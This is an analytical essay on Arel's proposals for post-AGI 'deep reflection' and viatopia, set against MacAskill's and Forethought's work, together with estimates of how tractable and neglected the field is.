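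In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had steered a session off course and asked its models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the models' suggestions with the human's. It preferred those of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. The results show rapid improvement at choosing what to try next, but they don't show that the models have better judgment overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen poorly. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

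Choosing an experiment is still different from choosing what a civilization should value, because a researcher can eventually see whether an experiment helped, but people who disagree about the good may also disagree about what counts as success. Arel partly accepts this distinction. He expects advanced AI to become better than people at devising strategy, but describes values and strategic direction as areas that people either can't or don't want to automate. His claim about values and who gets to set an AI's goals is therefore the part of his thesis that holds up best.

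His two predictions are also somewhat in tension. An AI that can carry out any institutional design could probably draft and compare dozens of new ones, so proposals written in advance would lose some of their advantage. Such proposals might still matter if leaders had only days to decide, or if they trusted ideas that people had already debated for years.

### Buying time to reflect

Good designs are of little use if leaders commit to one before anyone has compared them. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposes starting with a delay short enough to be feasible and letting people extend it. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for a month, which it could do alone without losing its lead, and its leaders might then decide they needed another month. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention on a constitution for the world after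 AGI. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again.

The delay could last months or thousands of years, and people would choose its length as they went along, with better AI advice than they have today. MacAskill takes the idea from a more sinister process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, until its rule became permanent.

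Forum readers of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* doubted that the good version would work so smoothly. One warned that people who favor rapid AI development would see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one, and might therefore oppose it. Another pointed out that a government entrenching itself keeps the same motive throughout, while the motives of people who are deliberating may change. This reader also thought a series of longer and longer temporary constitutions could itself be a gradual lock-in.

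Arel's account suggests why delegates might extend the delay. As people investigate how to reach a good future, they discover more crucial considerations, and each discovery gives them a reason to put off irreversible decisions. This would motivate delegates who care about getting the answer right more than those who expect to gain from an early settlement.

His own addition, the "diversity mechanism", is meant to produce the first pause. Leaders who gain the power to shape the future may simply adopt a plan for viatopia if it is the only well-developed one, but Arel thinks having dozens of attractive plans would make the need to stop and compare them obvious. So he proposes that people develop many competing plans now. He also suggests a possible "metatopia", in which several versions of viatopia run side by side and learn from each other, with enough coordination to stop one from destroying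 another.

A long list of designs would not make everyone deliberate. A leader with overwhelming power could pick the plan that best suited their interests, and rival factions could race to impose their favorites. The mechanism seems most useful for people who already want to choose well and have no settled plan. Working on several dozen designs would also stretch a small field. Arel estimated in June that 100 or fewer people were working on reflection, which would leave only a handful for each design.

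## October 2025 to December 2026: is the work tractable, and is it still neglected?

A good future may be as fragile and as valuable as Arel thinks, but people can act on that only if they know which actions make such a future more likely. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) raises this doubt about expansive longtermism. It considers candidate actions such as investing money to give away later, speeding up economic growth, settling space, and improving moral values and institutions. It reaches no firm conclusion about whether expansive longtermism is more plausible than a minimal version that concentrates on a few risks.

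The doubt is whether people can predict the effects of their work through long causal chains. If a technology could kill everyone, making it safer raises the chance that there will be a future at all. But someone who hopes to improve the far future through better schools has to predict how the pupils will behave, what institutions they will build, and whether any of this will survive centuries of other influences.

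Arel's case does not depend on the whole expansive view, because a handful of reliable projects would be enough to occupy the next few people. Doubts about tractability also apply more to some of his proposals than to others. Rules that make it harder to seize a government with AI could have visible effects within years. His "Children's Movement", which would help parents and society raise children with more care and autonomy, would need about two decades to produce its first adults. Arel writes that AGI is "almost here", so most of the benefit would come too late to influence its arrival. The proposal makes more sense in the slow transition he also considers, where human values continue to evolve for generations.

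### Tools for finding what works

Arel blames the difficulty on missing information, so most of the projects in the fourth essay of his October series are tools and institutions for gathering that information.

One is automated strategy research. Arel wants researchers to write a layered list of tasks for AI systems. The top layer is a bare instruction to find the best strategy, and lower layers break this into narrower questions with data, examples and detailed guidance. Weaker systems would start at the bottom, and stronger ones would need less help. He would also run many simulations of how different interventions might interact. Researchers can use a simulation to find out that two plans conflict, but its forecasts depend on the causal assumptions people put into it, and Greaves and Tarsney's doubt is about those assumptions.

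Another is Crux, a website Dony Christie was developing to spread crucial considerations quickly among researchers. Each user could post at most one a day, with a title that stated the point and an explanation that took no more than five minutes to read. Readers would rate each post, and votes would count for more from people whose early ratings had matched the community's eventual ones. This rewards people for predicting what the community will come to believe. A reader who correctly valued an idea that everyone else continued to ignore would lose influence, which is a serious flaw in a tool for finding neglected ideas.

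In a later Forum comment about a similar proposal, Arel said that AI could now make such a site almost trivial to build. He said the main obstacle was getting people to use it, which he had struggled with on Crux. His thesis is that AI will make implementation easy and leave direction as the hard part. His experience fits the first half of that thesis, but the hard part for Crux was adoption rather than direction.

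The third project copies Charity Entrepreneurship, an organization that researches ideas for new charities and selects people to found them. Arel would begin with 200 to 300 ideas, cut them to about 50 with quick estimates, ask experts about the best ten, study five in depth, and write two-year launch plans for two to four. The stages he describes add up to roughly 600 hours of work.

To pass, an idea would have to raise the likelihood of comprehensive reflection by a set percentage without adding to existential risk. Arel leaves the percentage as "X", but choosing a number would be easier than estimating whether an idea meets it. Nobody has run a trial of what makes a civilization reflect well, whereas someone planning a health charity can often look at trials of similar programs. Experts could still reject unworkable or plainly dangerous ideas, so the process would probably be better at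 removing bad projects than at ranking good ones.

Estimates of how much such work could achieve are rare. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who works at Forethought, guesses that a concerted research effort might raise the odds of a near-best future by a few percentage points. The post also contains a simple model in which extinction is 10% likely, a near-best future is 10% likely if humanity survives, and every other future in which humanity survives is 1% as good. On those assumptions, eliminating extinction risk would be worth as much as adding about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a near-best future given survival. (The post gives 1.9, which does not follow from its inputs.) A gain of a few points would be worth more than eliminating extinction risk in this model, but Bentham's Bulldog gives no derivation for the guess that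 such a gain is possible.

### Viatopia as a route to consent

To get what Arel calls "buy-in", advocates would have to persuade people to reflect before making large changes that are hard to reverse, and then get them to act on their conclusions. Few people want to optimize the distant future, so Arel would instead offer them viatopia, a society that people want for its own sake and that also tends towards reflection.

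In his sketch, AI first provides everyone with food, shelter, health care and financial security. People then have more time and energy for problems such as violence, education and the search for meaning. He expects them to care more about the far future as their other needs become less pressing. Society would speed up technologies for health and good government and slow down the most dangerous ones. AI advisers would help people reason about moral questions but let people make the decisions themselves.

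Arel calls this a very basic toy model and lists many ways it could fail. People may get used to abundance and want more, or compete for status, which abundance cannot supply to everyone. A comfortable majority might permanently settle for its current values. He also describes a "chicken and egg problem" in which a society cannot reward moral progress without already having some idea of what counts as progress.

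He adds that advocates don't need to talk to the public about the deep future or "weird sci-fi possibilities". Leaving these out would make viatopia easier to promote, but people might then support it without knowing where its designers hoped it would lead. Arel wants humanity to make an informed collective decision before anyone settles the wider universe. That decision would fix the problem if it took place.

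The existential compromise is meant for people who will never want an optimized future. Arel took the idea from Bostrom and Shulman, who considered how to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", hypothetical beings who can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. If the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%, the result is about 99.99% as good, for someone who wants to maximize total well-being, as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. An ordinary human may still find it more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because even a tiny share of the universe would be enormous by present standards.

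The bargain works because one side wants only a limited amount. It helps much less when both sides want as much of the universe as they can get. An equal split would give each side half of what it wanted, which is no better on average than tossing a coin for the whole. Arel lists such "competing maximizers" among the obstacles.

Even a successful division of the universe could have terrible results. On 29 August 2026, Arel wrote that he was worried about "Plan A" and similar proposals for international agreements. He imagined a deal in which China helped develop AGI and could then do whatever it wanted with a share of the universe, perhaps proportional to its population. Under such a deal, a dictator might gain permanent power over as many as 10⁵² future people.

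This worry also applies to his own compromise. Each side needs a guarantee that the others will respect its share, but that guarantee would also protect a tyrant from interference. Limits on what anyone may do within their share, such as a rule that residents may leave, would reduce the danger but give ambitious governments a reason not to sign. Arel had no solution and asked readers whether they knew of other plans.

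### Would AI companies and governments cooperate?

Arel looks for support from governments, the public and AI companies. He considers the US government the most important because most leading AI development happens in the United States. He expects it to need AI companies' help with national security, which would give the companies a chance to promote viatopia to policymakers. Members of the public could vote for suitable policies and ask companies for suitable products. Arel thinks existing institutions may not be enough, because powerful AI would accelerate whatever they already encourage, including addictive products and the pursuit of power. He hopes AI will search through huge numbers of possible treaties for ones that every party can accept.

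He considers the AI companies the most likely allies. They could show policymakers early on what AI can do, help research reflection, and build the most useful applications first. As evidence that they are sympathetic, he notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement that advanced AI should be safe and widely beneficial. He also cites OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit and the trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

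Arel acknowledges that some of this may be "safety washing" and that competition may push companies away from their ideals. He still thinks they would quite possibly return to those ideals once they had aligned advanced AI. But by then they might have more power than ever and less need for anyone's approval.

Hutchinson is more pessimistic about the same history. OpenAI and DeepMind talked a great deal about keeping the world safe when they began, but later events, such as the turnover of OpenAI's board, made it obvious to her how much some of the key people wanted power. Companies give up little by signing a statement of principles, so holding back a profitable system until a public deliberation had finished would be much stronger evidence that they were willing to make sacrifices.

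The companies do have some interest in the subject. Google DeepMind's institute published *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), in which the Cambridge academic Stephen Cave argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". However, publishing an outside academic's essay does not commit Google DeepMind to anything.

### How small is the field?

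In 2026, Arel proposed a "flourishing futures fellowship" to train people for this work. He wrote that about 1,000 people were working on AI safety, but closer to 10 to 50 on making the long-term future good. Fellows would spend six weeks on theory, including moral uncertainty, lock-in and viatopia. They would spend another six weeks either surveying possible interventions or researching one of their own, in areas such as AI rights, space governance and preventing coups.

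Arel asked for between $10,000 and $25,000, mostly for living costs so that he could work on the project full-time. He expected to need five to seven months to prepare the curriculum and launch about five groups at once. An organization called Sentient Futures had made an unsolicited offer to host the program, but he had not accepted it. As of his 29 August post, the fellowship was still not ready, and he invited people to sign up to hear when they could apply.

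Arel's counts are rough, and he gives no source for the 2026 figures. His 2025 count of 100 or fewer covered only Optimal Reflection, while the lower count of 10 to 50 covers a wider range of subjects. The difference therefore reflects his loose estimating more than any change in the field. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that around ten people are specifically trying to secure a near-best future. That matches the low end of Arel's range but, like Arel's estimate, comes from someone inside the field.

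The table takes Arel's counts and applies the two rates of diminishing returns used in the earlier comparison. Each result shows how much more one additional person would achieve in the smaller field than in the larger one if both were equally tractable.

| Arel's count | AI safety | Smaller field | Advantage with logarithmic returns | Advantage with slower diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
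| June 2025 | 1,200 | 100 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 2026, upper figure | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 2026, lower figure | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 5.6 |

We can also use these numbers to work out how much less tractable the smaller field could be before it lost its advantage. In the May 2026 comment that mentioned the lower tractability of trajectory change, Arel also wrote that AI safety was less neglected by "a couple orders of magnitude", about a factor of 100, and that this was "not enough to compensate". Taken literally, this means that the next person should work on AI safety. It also implies that trajectory change is over 100 times less tractable if returns are logarithmic, or about six times less if they diminish more slowly.

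He may have meant the reverse, since the rest of the comment argues for trajectory change. Barely anyone had looked at how tractable the work was, so he wanted at least a few people to find out. Bentham's Bulldog thinks at least 100 people should investigate a problem this large, even if they will probably find it unsolvable. These are good reasons to fund some exploratory research, but they don't justify moving a large part of the AI safety field into this work.

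### What growth would change

The field began to attract more attention in late 2025. In his October memo, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urged effective altruists to help the whole transition to a post-AGI society go well. He expanded an illustrative list of the movement's causes from five to 16, adding subjects such as AI character, democracy preservation and space governance. He wanted about 15% of the movement's people to work mainly outside its traditional causes, rising to 30% or more over time. He thought they would generally do more good there than through additional technical work on AI safety.

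MacAskill also explained why these areas had remained small. Technical safety researchers can join well-established training programs, and some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. Many of the other areas had almost no training programs and few organizations to join, so he expected most interested people to pursue other careers first and move into these areas later. Arel had met the same problem in May 2025, when asking on the Forum whether any funding existed for work on long-term trajectories outside existential risk. A shortage of positions makes one more researcher less valuable and someone who can create positions more valuable, which favors Arel's plans for a fellowship and an incubator.

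Others soon began to do similar work. The Better Futures Fellowship, which is not Arel's, scheduled its first groups of four to eight people for 31 August 2026. Fellows spend five weeks in discussions based on Forethought's research, then four weeks each producing a public piece of work. The organizers want people who work in AI safety, or are considering it, and would switch to a more neglected field. In one exercise, fellows decide which problems of the AI transition people can leave until later.

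In a field this small, even a few successful programs would quickly reduce the advantage of joining. If 30 graduates stayed in a field of ten people, the advantage would fall from 100 to 25, assuming logarithmic returns. Arel wrote in his proposal that almost no one was working on ways to expand the field at scale, but this was already less true by the end of the summer.

MacAskill compared the new agenda to a "second Enlightenment" that would work out the institutions and culture of the age of AGI. On 11 September 2026, Arel published a post whose title echoes the comparison, "Questions for the 'New Enlightenment' in the Age of AGI".

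### Where AI safety ends

All these counts depend on being able to tell the two fields apart. MacAskill, who does not count an AI takeover as extinction in the relevant sense, concludes that AI safety is already about who will guide the future. He sees a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 will permanently stop Earth-originating life from reaching the stars, but a more than 50% chance that something will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilization in that period. On this view, many AI safety researchers are already working on how good the future will be, and Arel's 10 to 50 are the people who do so under a particular name.

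The size of the field depends on how it is defined, even within Arel's own list of subjects. MacAskill estimates that effective altruists and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labor to AI safety as to preventing a small group of humans from using AI to seize extreme power. If AI safety has about 1,000 people, a tenth of its resources would be equivalent to 100 people, twice Arel's upper figure for the entire field. Preventing extreme concentrations of power is only one of the six areas his fellowship would cover. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists economists, philosophers and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic as planned speakers for a follow-up event. Few of them would appear in a count of people who specifically aim for the best possible future, although some of their work may help to bring it about.

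Arel answers part of this objection by noting that much AI safety work tries to make a system do what its user wants, which leaves open what people should want. He fears that obedient AI would accelerate society as it is now, with disastrous results. Making AI follow instructions is a different job from designing institutions for choosing goals, even if both influence who controls the future.

But in a note to his October shortlist, Arel worried that he had understated the value of deep reflection, because much or most of that value might come from preventing extinction after people have learned to align AI. If so, the work would be more valuable than his June comparison implied, and harder to separate from the cause he compared it with.

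For someone choosing a project, the differences within the field may matter more than its total size. In February 2026, MacAskill asked participants at the Existential Security Summit where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. Concentration of human power came first, just ahead of misaligned AI. Governance after AGI tied for third, and space governance came last of nine. Only 16 people answered, and they were probably not representative. Still, even people who take these questions seriously seem to see large differences between subjects that Arel puts in the same field.
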